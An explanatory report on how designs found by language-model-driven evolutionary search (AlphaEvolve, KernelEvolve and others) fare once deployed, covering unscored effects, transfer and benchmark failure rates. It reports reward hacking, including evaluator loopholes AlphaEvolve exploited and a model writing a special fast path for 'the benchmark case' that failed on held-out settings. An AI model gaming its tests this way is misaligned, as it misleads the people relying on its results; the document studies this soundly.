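# What happens when algorithms and designs found by automated search are put to use in the real world

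## What is a search with an external evaluator, and why does deployment raise a question?

In a search with an external evaluator, one component generates candidate designs, a separate program scores each one, and a simple loop keeps the high scorers and builds new candidates from them. Computer scientists have evolved programs this way for decades, using hand-written rules to alter the candidates, and call it genetic programming. In the newer systems, a large language model alters the candidates, so the search can draw on what the model has learned about programming.

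The best known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The system's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025), already listed uses in Google's data centers, chip design and AI training. By May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described it as a core component of Google's infrastructure. That July, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its release to all of the company's cloud customers. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, which evolved single short functions and found new results in combinatorics.

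### How the loop runs

A person starts a run by supplying a seed program and an evaluator. The seed program is a working first attempt at the task, with comments marking the code that the search may change. In AlphaEvolve, it can be as crude as one-line functions that return a constant (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The evaluator is code, usually a single Python function, that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, with higher scores being better. The search then repeats five steps in a loop.

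1. A controller draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others that serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from those programs, their scores and any background the user has added, such as equations or papers.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of a passage to find in the parent and new code to put in its place.
4. The controller applies the edit, and the evaluator runs and scores the resulting child program.
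5. The child goes into the database with its score, where later rounds can draw on it.

When the run ends, the user takes the highest-scoring program from the database and puts it to use. Runs vary widely in length. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the retailer Coolblue needed only 200 iterations to improve its demand forecasts, while the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks.

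The database keeps a varied set of programs, not just the best ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that is useful in a later one. Users can arrange the evaluation in stages, with quick tests first, so that faulty candidates drop out early. This matters when a full evaluation takes a long time to compute, and Novikov and colleagues say that around 100 hours of computing for a single candidate is feasible.

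The system was also tested with parts removed in turn to see how much each contributes. On a matrix multiplication task, results got worse when the model received the same seed program every time instead of building on earlier winning programs, and also when the system used only a small language model. The system's ability therefore depends on both the loop and the model.

In the commercial version of AlphaEvolve, Google supplies the language models, the database and the component that writes the prompts, but customers must design the evaluator themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. AlphaEvolve never runs the evaluator, which can be on any machine the customer chooses. It sends out programs and receives scores, according to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*. Scores and test output are the loop's only information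 about the task, apart from what the language model already contains and what the user writes into the prompt.

### The terms, in one invented example

Suppose a parcel firm wants a rule for choosing which address a van should visit next. The search starts from a seed program that sends the van to the nearest remaining address. An evaluator replays last year's orders on a digital street map, adds up the kilometers the vans would have driven, and gives a higher score for a lower total. After testing a few thousand candidates, the search finds a rule with a total 6% lower than the seed's, and the firm installs it in every van.

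The *artifact* is what a search selects for use, here the winning rule. In other searches it may be a circuit, a kernel (a small, heavily used routine that runs on a chip) or a program that directs an AI agent. The *proposer* generates candidates, here the language model, and the *evaluator* is the program or test that scores them. The *evaluator's model* is the part of the world that the evaluator represents, here the street map and last year's orders. It can be a simulation, but Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* also lists empirical tests and direct calculations. When a team times a kernel on a real chip, the evaluator's model is that chip and the inputs the team chose.

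An artifact's *interface* is the set of inputs it can read and outputs through which it can act. The delivery rule reads addresses and distances and returns one address. It cannot change a price or telephone a customer. Some real interfaces are about as narrow. For example, the rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers reads four numbers and returns one.

When the vans start driving the shortest routes, they happen to pass a primary school at half past eight, and households at the edge of town get their parcels last every day. The vans also burn less fuel, so the air improves slightly. These are all *unscored effects*, consequences of the deployed artifact that do not enter its score. As the cleaner air shows, such effects need not be bad.

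A real project at the logistics company FM Logistic closely resembles the invented one. It used AlphaEvolve to group warehouse orders, 16 at a time, so that workers would travel the least total distance. Each proposed change went through a simulation meant to mirror the working warehouse, and Trans.info, a transport news site, reported that the project's success depended on how "better" was scored. Google Cloud listed the problems behind the project as lost time, wear on the fleet and late orders. A score based on distance alone would reflect wear and lateness only to the extent that they rise and fall with distance.

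Users can add a missing effect to the score. Coolblue's evaluator combined forecast accuracy over 7 and 28 days, with a strict penalty for forecasting too little demand, because the company wanted to avoid empty shelves. AlphaEvolve also lets users have a language model grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as a program's simplicity. But someone has to think of the effect and find a way to measure it before deployment. The parcel firm could add a penalty for driving past schools, but it probably wouldn't think to do so until someone complained.

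If h(a) is the score of an artifact a, the search returns the candidate among a₁, …, aₙ with the largest h. Let u(a) be an unscored effect, such as the number of vans passing the school. The selection rule doesn't refer to u, so the search doesn't directly favor raising or lowering it. It can still change u a lot if short routes tend to use the streets by the school. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a search favors high scorers, and it grows with the number of candidates and rounds.

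A good score also doesn't determine which artifact a search produces. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 points where a search had found a new best program and reran the same language model prompt ten times for each. The model almost never reproduced the original program. It usually wrote a different one that worked, and the median rerun reached 76% of the original score. The same point in a search can therefore lead to several rather different programs, and they may differ in unscored effects, which nobody compared.

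Unscored effects are easy to confuse with *reward hacking*, raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose the firm's simulator marked a parcel as delivered whenever a van came within fifty meters of the address. The search might then settle on a rule under which vans never stop. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve found loopholes in their problem set-ups, for example where the evaluator checked only selected points for a condition that should have held everywhere. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes an everyday example in which code is fast but subtly wrong in ways the tests do not catch.

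Google Cloud recommends two standard defenses against reward hacking. The first is to treat correctness as a hard gate, so that a wrong candidate fails however fast it is or however few resources it uses. The second, given in *Reward hacking prevention*, is to check winners on held-out data. A *held-out test* is run after the search, on cases the user kept out of it. It gives evidence about *transfer*, which is whether an artifact's advantage under the evaluator survives in conditions that were not measured during the search.

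Such a test usually applies the same score to new cases. The parcel firm would replay a month of orders that the search had never used, which could expose a rule that fits only last year's customers. The test would not reveal the traffic at the school, because the evaluator still reports only total kilometers. So the delivery rule could be free of reward hacking and transfer perfectly, and still have the same unscored effects.

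### Why AI safety researchers care

Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI system able to do very difficult things must use *consequentialist planning*, which means predicting the outcomes of its possible actions in the world, comparing those outcomes and acting on the comparison. On this view, a very capable system will be goal-directed whether or not its builders wanted that, and it will be dangerous if its goals are wrong.

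One reply is to use *external search*, in which a loop outside the AI model proposes, scores and selects options, aiming only at an explicit score that people can read and change. The parcel firm's loop compares kilometer totals on a map. It doesn't need to predict how the town will change once the vans follow the new rule, or prefer one outcome for the town over another. A stronger search of this kind would get better at lowering kilometer totals and, it seems, at nothing else. The search is not fully separate from the model, because a more capable language model makes better proposals, and its internal reasoning is not selected by the kilometer score. Still, the explicit comparison of options happens outside the model, where engineers can inspect it.

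Deployment raises a question because the score covers only a model of part of the world, while the artifact acts in the real world, among people and machines that the evaluator never represented. A company may copy it into every van or data center it owns. Customers and other software adjust to it, and some artifacts speed up the development of the next AI system. The question is whether a stronger search makes these unscored effects larger without limit. If it does, the open-ended consequences that external search was supposed to keep out may return through deployment. The reply is much more convincing if the effects stay within limits set by the interface and by the people in charge.

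### Three meanings of "unbounded"

*Unbounded consequences* here are effects that grow with the strength of the search and that neither the interface nor the people in charge limit. "Unbounded" can still refer to the size of an effect, to its being steered toward some end, or to its escaping correction. In practice, an effect can have one of these properties without the others, so each is a separate test below.

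The size of a rule's side effects depends partly on how many vans use it. A rule that sends one van past a school causes a nuisance, but it becomes a public problem when ten thousand vans follow it. Much of this growth comes from the firm's decision to copy the rule, which has little to do with how extensive the search was. The search itself would be responsible only if more candidates and more rounds produced rules with larger side effects per van. The interface also limits what a rule can do, since even the worst choice only sends a van to an address on the list.

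A system steers toward an outcome if, when something blocks the outcome, it finds another way to bring it about. Suppose the town council closes the school street. The delivery rule picks whichever route is now shortest, and the traffic at the school stops. A system steering toward that traffic would have found another way to produce it. The rule does steer toward short routes, in the thin sense that it finds a new one when the map changes, but its unscored effects, such as the school traffic, are by-products that it does nothing to preserve. Steering is the sense closest to the original worry about goal-directed AI, but a system can have an enormous effect without steering toward it.

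An artifact can escape correction if people cannot notice its effects, trace them to the artifact or undo them. A dispatcher can restore the old delivery rule in an afternoon, provided somebody connects the school's complaints with a software update. Hardware is harder to correct. Google DeepMind reported that Google had built a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers cannot rewrite a finished chip the way they rewrite a scheduling rule. If a harmful flaw in the circuit got past every check before manufacture, the owners would have to work around it or replace the hardware, even though the circuit has no goals and its only interface is a set of wires.

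## What has been put into production, and what was measured there?

The best-documented deployment of an evolved algorithm or design is in Google's data centers, where a rule found by AlphaEvolve helps decide which machine runs each incoming job. AlphaEvolve's developers have published the formula, how they tested it and one measurement of its effect across the whole fleet. Reports of most other deployments give a headline percentage and much less detail.

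### The rule for placing jobs

Borg is the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Each job needs some processing power, counted in CPUs, and some memory. A machine can run out of one before the other. If it has 24 GB of free memory but no free CPU, it can't take another job, so the memory sits idle. Engineers call this idle capacity *stranded resources*. A company that strands less can run more jobs on the same machines.

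The rule gives each machine a score. Let c be the job's CPU requirement divided by the machine's free CPU, and let m be the job's memory requirement divided by the machine's free memory. The formula that Novikov and colleagues published is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg tends to place a job on the machine with the highest score, although other objectives also affect the choice. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB, and four machines have room for it.

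| Free CPUs | Free memory | c | m | Score | Left over after placing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 GB | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.1 | 38 CPUs, 152 GB |
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| 4 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.25 | 2 CPUs, 24 GB |
| 2 | 32 GB | 1 | 0.25 | −5.5 | no CPUs, 24 GB |

The machine with 2 free CPUs ranks worst because the job would use both and leave 24 GB of memory without any CPU to use it. The terms m/c and c/m cause this. Their sum is lowest, at 2, when the job takes equal shares of the machine's free CPU and free memory, and it rises as the shares move apart. The rule therefore favors machines whose free resources are in the same proportions as the job's needs, here 4 GB per CPU. The terms c and m on their own favor machines where the job takes up little of the free space, so the machine with 40 free CPUs ranks above the one with 4 free CPUs and 16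 GB, even though both have the right proportions.

Proportions count for more than space. Only machines with enough capacity get a score, so c and m can't exceed 1, and a machine with the right proportions scores at least −4, the score it gets when the job fills it exactly. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, m/c and c/m alone add up to more than 4, so the machine scores below −4 and ranks below every machine with the right proportions, however much space it has.

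Many packing rules fill the tightest gap first, which keeps other machines empty. Data centers need empty machines for system updates and very large virtual machines, according to Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, which deals with a similar packing problem in cloud computing. AlphaEvolve's formula has no term for keeping machines empty, so on its own it would send a small job to an empty machine ahead of a half-full one with the same proportions. Borg's other objectives may well prevent this, but Novikov and colleagues don't describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether the new rule changed the supply of empty machines.

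### From the simulator to the fleet

The search started from the rule Borg already used. An early version of AlphaEvolve tested candidates in a simulator of Google's data centers, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity across the fleet. The developers then tested the best candidate on recent workloads not used in the search. The new rule beat the existing one there too, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet.

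Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been running for over a year by May 2025.

Google chose the evolved code over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by trial and error to rank the machines. The code performed better and was easier to understand, predict, debug and deploy. Readers can check the scores in the table above with a calculator, which they could not do with a neural network's output.

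The rule can also do little damage. Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run a job, and the rule only ranks those. A bad rule could waste capacity or crowd jobs together on busy machines, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory to run it.

The 0.7% is good evidence of transfer, but it concerns the same quantity the search was trying to improve. Novikov and colleagues give an average without error bars and don't explain how they estimated what the old rule would have stranded. They also don't report whether the rollout caused any incidents or how it affected latency (how long users wait for a response) and power consumption. Moving jobs to different machines could change either. For example, two jobs on the same machine compete for its cache, a small store of fast memory, and the formula doesn't account for this. Google presumably monitors such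 things, and the effects may be tiny, but nobody outside the company can check.

Soon after AlphaEvolve was announced, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the results at Google seemed impressive but that "not enough information is given" to evaluate them in depth. He added that he lacked the expertise to judge them reliably even with more information. He asked the developers to publish the human time, number of attempts and computing used for their failures as well as their successes.

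### Training runs and chips

AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it uses to propose candidates. Training a language model involves multiplying very large matrices, and the kernel that does this splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the chip. Google's engineers used to spend months writing rules for choosing the tile size.

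AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule for choosing the tile size in one important kernel. The score was the kernel's running time on real TPUs, Google's AI chips, using matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users. The developers used half of the shapes in the search and kept the other half for testing. Tile size doesn't change the mathematical operation the kernel performs, so the search couldn't gain speed by computing the wrong thing.

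Google has put the new rule into production. It made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 4 to 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version couldn't save more than that. A longer search for better tile sizes could therefore shorten a training run only slightly, although any time saved also lets work on the next model start sooner.

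Less is known about the circuit that went into Google's chips. AlphaEvolve edited an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices, working in Verilog, a hardware design language. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing its function. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Novikov and colleagues mention that design tools used later in the process found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway. They don't say how much area or power the change saved.

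In their May 2026 review of AlphaEvolve's first year, Novikov and colleagues quote Google's Jeff Dean on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon of the next TPUs. This may or may not be the same circuit, and they give no measurements for it either.

Another result from 2025 may not have been put into production. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a standard kernel for one of the main steps in a language model, and made it 32% faster. It also sped up the preparation of the kernel's inputs and the processing of its outputs by 15%. Each candidate had to match the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The code belonged to a model already in large-scale use, but Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the faster version was deployed.

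### Storage and compiled programs

Spanner is one of Google's main databases. Its storage system writes new data to fresh files, and a background process called compaction merges them later. Merging rewrites the same data, often several times. *Write amplification* is the ratio of the data written to storage to the data in the original request. AlphaEvolve refined Spanner's compaction rules and reduced this ratio by 20%, according to the 2026 review.

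When a database compacts its files less often, it writes less, but it usually has to accept a trade-off: queries may have to search more files, and outdated copies may be kept for longer. AlphaEvolve may have found rules that avoid these drawbacks, but Novikov and colleagues report only the 20% reduction in writes, with no figures for reading speed or storage space. They also don't say whether the reduction was measured on live databases or in a test.

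The same review credits AlphaEvolve with insights for compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. It reports that new compiler strategies reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. That figure probably comes from Magellan, a system that uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite the decision rules inside a compiler. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) worked mainly on inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of that function's code. Inlining can make a program larger or smaller, depending on what the compiler can then delete. The evolved rule determines whether to inline each call. The compiler checks that inlining is legal before it applies the rule, so a poor rule can make a program too large but not incorrect.

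On more than ten programs that Google uses in production, the evolved rule reduced size by 8.79% on average. Google already had a neural network for this decision that achieved 8.52%, so the gain over what was already in use was about a quarter of a percentage point. The evolved rule is also short, at 143 lines of code. The hand-written rule in LLVM, the compiler framework that Google uses, takes up 2,115 lines, though it also has to serve purposes other than size. When Chen and colleagues tried the evolved rule on four consecutive monthly snapshots of a changing program, its savings stayed between 5.75% and 5.95%. They don't report that Google has adopted it.

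Inlining for speed was harder. With one Gemini model, the search stopped improving at rules that made the test program 2.4% slower than LLVM's own rule did. A newer Gemini model, starting from scratch, had not beaten LLVM's rule after about a week. The search beat LLVM's rule, by 0.61%, only when the newer model started from the older one's best rule.

AI-PROPELLER, a Google project built on Magellan, decides where each piece of a program's code sits in memory, which affects the program's speed but not its results. Processors run faster when pieces of code used one after another lie close together. Google's existing tool, Propeller, rearranges the code within each function and moves rarely used parts out of the way. AI-PROPELLER can also interleave pieces of different functions. *AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Clang, a widely used compiler,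 where the existing tool had placed two related functions 25 KB apart and the new layout put the relevant pieces within 0.2 KB of each other.

Gains from a better layout are small, so the score had to be precise. The team ran every candidate ten times on real hardware and read the processor's performance counters. They locked the processor at 75% of its peak frequency and switched off its automatic speed boost, its ability to run two threads on one core, and a security feature that randomizes memory addresses. This reduced the variation between runs to 0.02–0.04%, but it also made the test machines less like ordinary servers, which normally have these features on.

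The search took 2.7 days and produced a layout policy that made Clang 1.6% faster than the best existing method. The policy also helped two common database programs, LevelDB and Redis. It made no difference on Google Search, so the team tuned a separate version on Search's own test workload. That version made Search 0.23% faster than the layout Google uses in production. Its settings were quite different from the Clang version's. For example, it considered splitting sequences of up to 53 blocks of code, compared with 213 for Clang. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues argue that even 0.23% is valuable at Google's scale, but they don't report that Google has switched Search to the new layout.

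### Advertising models at Meta

The largest reported gains in production come from Meta. The company often uses more than 1,500 models to choose ads, running them on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips. Each kind of chip needs its own kernels, and an expert can take weeks to write one. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, describes a search system that writes one in hours. A paper of the same title by the KernelEvolve Team (2026) gives the technical details.

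The score is the reference version's running time divided by the candidate's, so a score of 2 means the candidate is twice as fast. Candidates that crash or fail the accuracy check get zero. The reference version is written in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI. The blog post describes the accuracy check as "bitwise", which would require identical output, but the paper reports a check that allowed small numerical differences for at least one kernel. Such tolerances are normal because fast kernels often round numbers differently, but all candidates within the tolerance count as equally correct in the score.

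Individual kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as their PyTorch versions. Meta reports that an ads model, Andromeda, handled over 60% more requests on Nvidia chips than a version that already used highly optimized kernels, and that another ads model trained over 25% faster on MTIA chips. Meta's post presents both as production results but doesn't describe how Meta measured them.

The winning kernels are highly specialized. One, for an operation called convolution, was 2.3 times as fast as PyTorch on the input shape that Meta's models use, but took about twice as long as PyTorch on a much larger shape chosen at random. Meta expected this, and its software checks the input's shape and uses the chip maker's standard library where the evolved kernel would be slower.

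A new kernel can be worth far more than its speedup suggests if it makes extra servers unnecessary. When an MTIA chip has no kernel for one small step in preparing the data, Meta may have to run that step on separate CPU servers, which adds a trip across the network. In one comparison by the KernelEvolve Team, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds without the extra servers, and within 97 milliseconds with them. The comparison illustrates the delay a missing kernel can cause, but Meta didn't present it as a before-and-after measurement of an evolved kernel.

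Faster kernels may also affect people. The KernelEvolve Team writes that they improve measures of user engagement, which are correlated with advertising revenue. A kernel only turns arrays of numbers into other arrays, but the computing capacity it frees goes to a system that chooses people's ads. Neither the post nor the paper has data on how users or advertisers fared.

### Google Cloud's customers

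FM Logistic's warehouse project is the clearest example of a deployment outside the technology industry. According to Google Cloud, its score included the distance workers travel and penalties for overloading a forklift, missing pending orders, assigning the same box twice, serving newer orders before older ones and taking too long to compute. Late orders therefore affected the score, at least indirectly.

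FM Logistic integrated the evolved solution in early 2026 at a warehouse that operates around the clock and has more than 17,700 picking locations. Trans.info reported that this is a single site in Poland. The company reports a 10.4% reduction in distance traveled, or over 15,000 kilometers a year. The yearly figure must be a projection, because Google was already citing it in May 2026, a few months after the integration. FM Logistic also reports faster order handling, and its chief information officer mentions better working conditions, but neither claim is supported by figures.

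Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius collected statements from other customers, who are at very different stages. Coolblue improved on its production forecast by over 5%, and Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. In "early testing" on benchmark data, the software company Kinaxis improved forecast accuracy by more than 22% and cut running time by over 90%. The chip maker Infineon reports only initial experiments. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, AlphaEvolve supplies candidates, and engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

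The chemical company BASF used AlphaEvolve to build a model of its supply network, including its planners' decisions. The search drew on three years of inventory, demand and production data. According to Google Cloud, BASF wanted the model to support its planners rather than replace them. A planner who recognizes a bad recommendation can overrule it.

These accounts come from a company selling a product and from customers it chose to feature. They don't include customers who tried AlphaEvolve and gained nothing. Headline figures can also be the high end of a range. The advertising group WPP reports accuracy gains of 5 to 10% depending on the use, while the 2026 review gives 10%.

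### The deployments compared

The table covers the main cases, including two that may not have reached production. Every figure comes from a company that built, uses or sells the algorithm or design. Almost all the production figures measure either the quantity that the search scored or something that follows closely from it, as training time does from kernel speed.

| Artifact | What was scored | What limits it | Measured in production? | Who reports it |
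|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg ranking rule | Performance on past workloads in a data center simulator | Ranks only machines that can run the job | Yes, 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Novikov and colleagues |
| Gemini tiling rule | Kernel running time on real TPUs | Chooses tile sizes and leaves the operation unchanged | In production, with 1% less training time; method of measurement not given | Novikov and colleagues |
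| TPU circuit | Area and power | Must keep the same function and pass designers' checks | No figures | Novikov and colleagues |
| Spanner compaction rules | Not published | Control how the database merges its files | 20% less write amplification; place of measurement not given | Novikov and colleagues, 2026 review |
| Magellan inlining rule | Size of the compiled program | Answers yes or no, and only where inlining is legal | No rollout reported | Chen and colleagues |
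| AI-PROPELLER layout | Hardware counters on controlled machines | Moves code without changing its results | No rollout reported; 0.23% faster in tests on Search | Mamatha Ananda and colleagues |
| KernelEvolve kernels | Speed relative to PyTorch, or zero if the output is wrong | Fixed inputs and outputs, with standard libraries as a fallback | Yes, over 60% more requests handled by one ads model | Meta |
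| FM Logistic order grouping | Travel distance, with penalties | Groups warehouse orders, 16 at a time | In use at one site, with 10.4% less distance; yearly saving projected | FM Logistic |
| Coolblue demand forecast | Forecast error over 7 and 28 days, with a penalty for forecasting too little | Produces a forecast for use in purchasing | Over 5% better than the production forecast; no results from live use | Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius |

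The limits in the table differ in strength. Borg separately checks which machines can run a job, but a demand forecast has no comparable safeguard. If Coolblue buys stock based on a bad forecast, it ends up with too many or too few washing machines unless somebody notices the error in time.

### Results without a deployment

Power grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at low cost, without overloading a line or letting voltages drift out of range. Engineers call this the AC optimal power flow problem. Exact methods can be slow, so researchers train neural networks to propose solutions quickly. A solution is feasible if it obeys the laws of physics and stays within the equipment's limits. According to the 2026 review, AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of cases in which a neural network found a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%.

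Kohli and Vahdat, in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, say this work demonstrated a potential to stabilize grids "in simulations", and Google hasn't announced that any grid operator uses it. An operator who did would still need another method for the remaining cases, up to 12% of the total. A feasible plan, meaning one that respects every limit on the grid, can also burn far more fuel than necessary, and the review doesn't give the cost of the network's solutions.

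The review also reports that AlphaEvolve helped Google tune models that estimate the risk of wildfires, floods, tornadoes and other natural hazards, and that overall accuracy across 20 categories rose by 5%. It doesn't mention any emergency service that relies on the improved models, and it doesn't give accuracy for each category, so predictions for some kinds of disaster may have got worse.

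## How often do designs that win the test fail in real use?

Researchers who recheck optimized designs under more realistic conditions have found failure rates between 30% and 74%. The rate depends on the task, the length of the search, what they count as a failure, and whether the rate is a share of all designs or only of those that won the test. These figures all come from benchmarks, because companies publish the deployments that worked and rarely say how many winning designs they discarded.

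Researchers often count overfitting and reward hacking together, though they are different problems. An overfitted design suits the tested cases better than the cases it meets later, like a delivery rule that fits only last year's customers. Its score is accurate for the cases tested. In reward hacking, the score itself is wrong, as when the parcel firm's simulator counted deliveries by vans that never stopped. Held-out cases can expose overfitting but not necessarily reward hacking, since the faulty simulator would count next month's undelivered parcels too. Some designs fall in between, such as a program that stores the answers to the test questions. It gets every tested case right but defeats the purpose of the test, and researchers usually call this reward hacking.

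### Kernels inside working models

A kernel can be very fast on its own without making the AI model around it much faster. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by giving five AI agents about 130 kernels and larger building blocks from 11 models, including language models, an image generator and a protein structure predictor. The agents spent 6,900 agent-hours trying to beat the versions that human experts had written for production software. A new version counted as a winner if it gave correct results in every test case and ran at least as fast as the production version.

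On this test, kernels from four of the five agents ran on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production versions, depending on the agent and the size of the building block. The fifth agent, a small model trained specifically to write kernels, did not beat the production versions on average.

Oliaro and colleagues then put the winning kernels into the 11 models and ran real workloads. After they removed every kernel that broke a model, the agents' average speeds ranged from 0.96 to 1.25 times the production speed. Language model serving, the most common use, stayed within 6% of the production speed.

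Arithmetic explains much of the shrinkage. If a kernel takes up a share p of a model's running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole model becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. A kernel that takes up 10% of the running time and becomes 6.6 times as fast therefore speeds up the model by only about 9%. The best agent overall, KDA, shows that removing broken kernels was not the main reason for the small gains. It kept 160 of the 171 kernels it had optimized separately, and the models still ran only 1.13 times as fast. The gains were larger where the new kernels accounted for most of the running time, up to 2.2 times for one object detector. Meta's report of over 60% more requests for one ads model is therefore not implausible, but it is far above what these agents usually achieved.

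Small gains can also disappear when the standard software improves. Oliaro and colleagues compared two versions of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, released 127 days apart. On the same Nvidia chips, the median model handled 7% more work with the newer version. A company that had replaced the older version's kernels with its own, which were 5% faster, could have gained more by waiting for the update.

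Most sets of winning designs didn't work without repairs. Each agent produced two sets, one by optimizing every block separately and one by building larger blocks on its own finished smaller ones. With 11 models, that made 110 trials, of which only 22 (20%) ran correctly without repairs. In 72 trials the model crashed, and in 15 it ran but produced wrong output.

The crashes had mundane causes. Production software often uses a compiler that reads a model's code in advance and prepares a faster version, and some of the new kernels contained code that this compiler couldn't process. Others were written for a fixed number of requests at a time, but that number varies in real service. Others crashed on input sizes that the kernel test had never produced. Of the 245 removed kernels whose fault the researchers could identify, 86% had compiler conflicts or crashed, and another 27, or 11%, ran without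 crashing but gave wrong output. One set made the image generator FLUX produce nothing but texture.

Test inputs can also differ from real ones in ways that are easy to miss. Many large language models send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Oliaro and colleagues fed one such model real user requests and then random text of the same length. Only 4 of the 16 busiest experts were the same in both cases. A kernel tuned on random text would therefore be tuned for a different pattern of expert use than real requests produce.

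Designs that won separately also sometimes failed when combined. A layer of a model contains smaller kernels, and the agents had first optimized each layer with the production versions of those kernels inside it. When the researchers replaced these with the agents' own kernels, 26 of the 71 winning layers (37%) gave wrong results. Some of the rest lost much of their speed. One block went from 30 times as fast as the production version to 7 times as fast.

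When the agents wrote the larger blocks on top of their own finished kernels from the start, they produced 80 correct winning layers, compared with the 45 that remained after the earlier combination. The failure came from testing the kernels outside the larger blocks where they would be used, and including those blocks in the test fixed much of it.

Choosing an agent by its results on isolated kernels would also have led to the wrong choice. Claude Code, a general coding agent, matched or beat KDA at every level of that test, but its separately optimized kernels could be made to work in only 6 of the 11 models, while KDA's worked in all 11. KDA uses the same language model as Claude Code, with added rounds of planning and review.

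The benchmark's 20% figure is limited evidence about companies like Google, for two reasons. Oliaro and colleagues didn't test evolutionary search, mainly because of its cost. They also installed the kernels unchanged, whereas a company's engineers would normally fix a crash before release. The crashes show how much work is left after a search. The wrong outputs are more worrying because they can go unnoticed unless someone checks for them.

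### Designs that fit only the tested settings

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied an actual but very simple evolutionary loop. The loop keeps a single best program, prompts a language model for a new version, and replaces the old one only if the new one scores higher. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, wrote kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography on an Apple chip. Runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

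Each task had several settings, such as the size of the problem or the type of number involved. The search usually used three of them, and Gallego kept one back until the end. The task descriptions called for code that would work for any setting, and nobody asked the models to exploit the test. In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the settings used in the search. In 16 of these runs (30%), the advantage didn't carry over to the held-out setting.

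The paper describes four ways this happened. The table gives an example of each, along with the harmless cases, and shows speeds relative to the starting program.

| What the program did | Cases among the 16 | Example | Speed on tested settings | Speed on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned the code for tested settings and neglected the rest | 9 | Step in a cryptographic proof, by Opus | 8.14 | 0.90 |
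| Contained an error in code that the tested settings never ran | 2 | Table lookup proof, by Gemini | 36.5 | Wrong result |
| Included special code for a held-out setting named in the task description | None; 4 such programs passed | Step in the Kyber encryption standard, by GPT-5.5 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Relied on patterns in the test data | 3 | Sorting points into buckets, by Gemini | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Reached the limit of the hardware, with no fault in the program | 2 | Number transform, by Gemini | 1.40 | 1.01 |

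In the first example, every tested setting used formulas of degree 2. Opus wrote a fast path for that degree, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation, and left a slower path for all other degrees. The held-out setting used degree 3, so it ran on the slower path.

A program can perform poorly in an untested setting even when its code has no separate path for that setting. One task was multiplication in GF(2¹²⁸), a system of 128-bit numbers used in encryption. Opus rewrote a shared subroutine so that each thread kept small tables of precomputed values. In the tested mode, each thread used the subroutine 3 times, and the program ran 2.10 times as fast as before. The held-out mode handles larger numbers and needs the subroutine 15 times per thread. There, the tables no longer fit in the processor's fastest storage, and the program ran at 0.34 times its original speed, though its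 answers were still correct. The code contained no suspicious special cases, and Opus's recorded reasoning never mentioned the held-out mode.

The errors in the second row of the table were just as hard to see. The Gemini program used a constant that was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion, but only in the code for a type of number that never came up during the search. In the other case, Opus wrote a statistical simulation that was 10.6 times as fast for problems with 8, 16 or 32 dimensions but failed for problems with 24.

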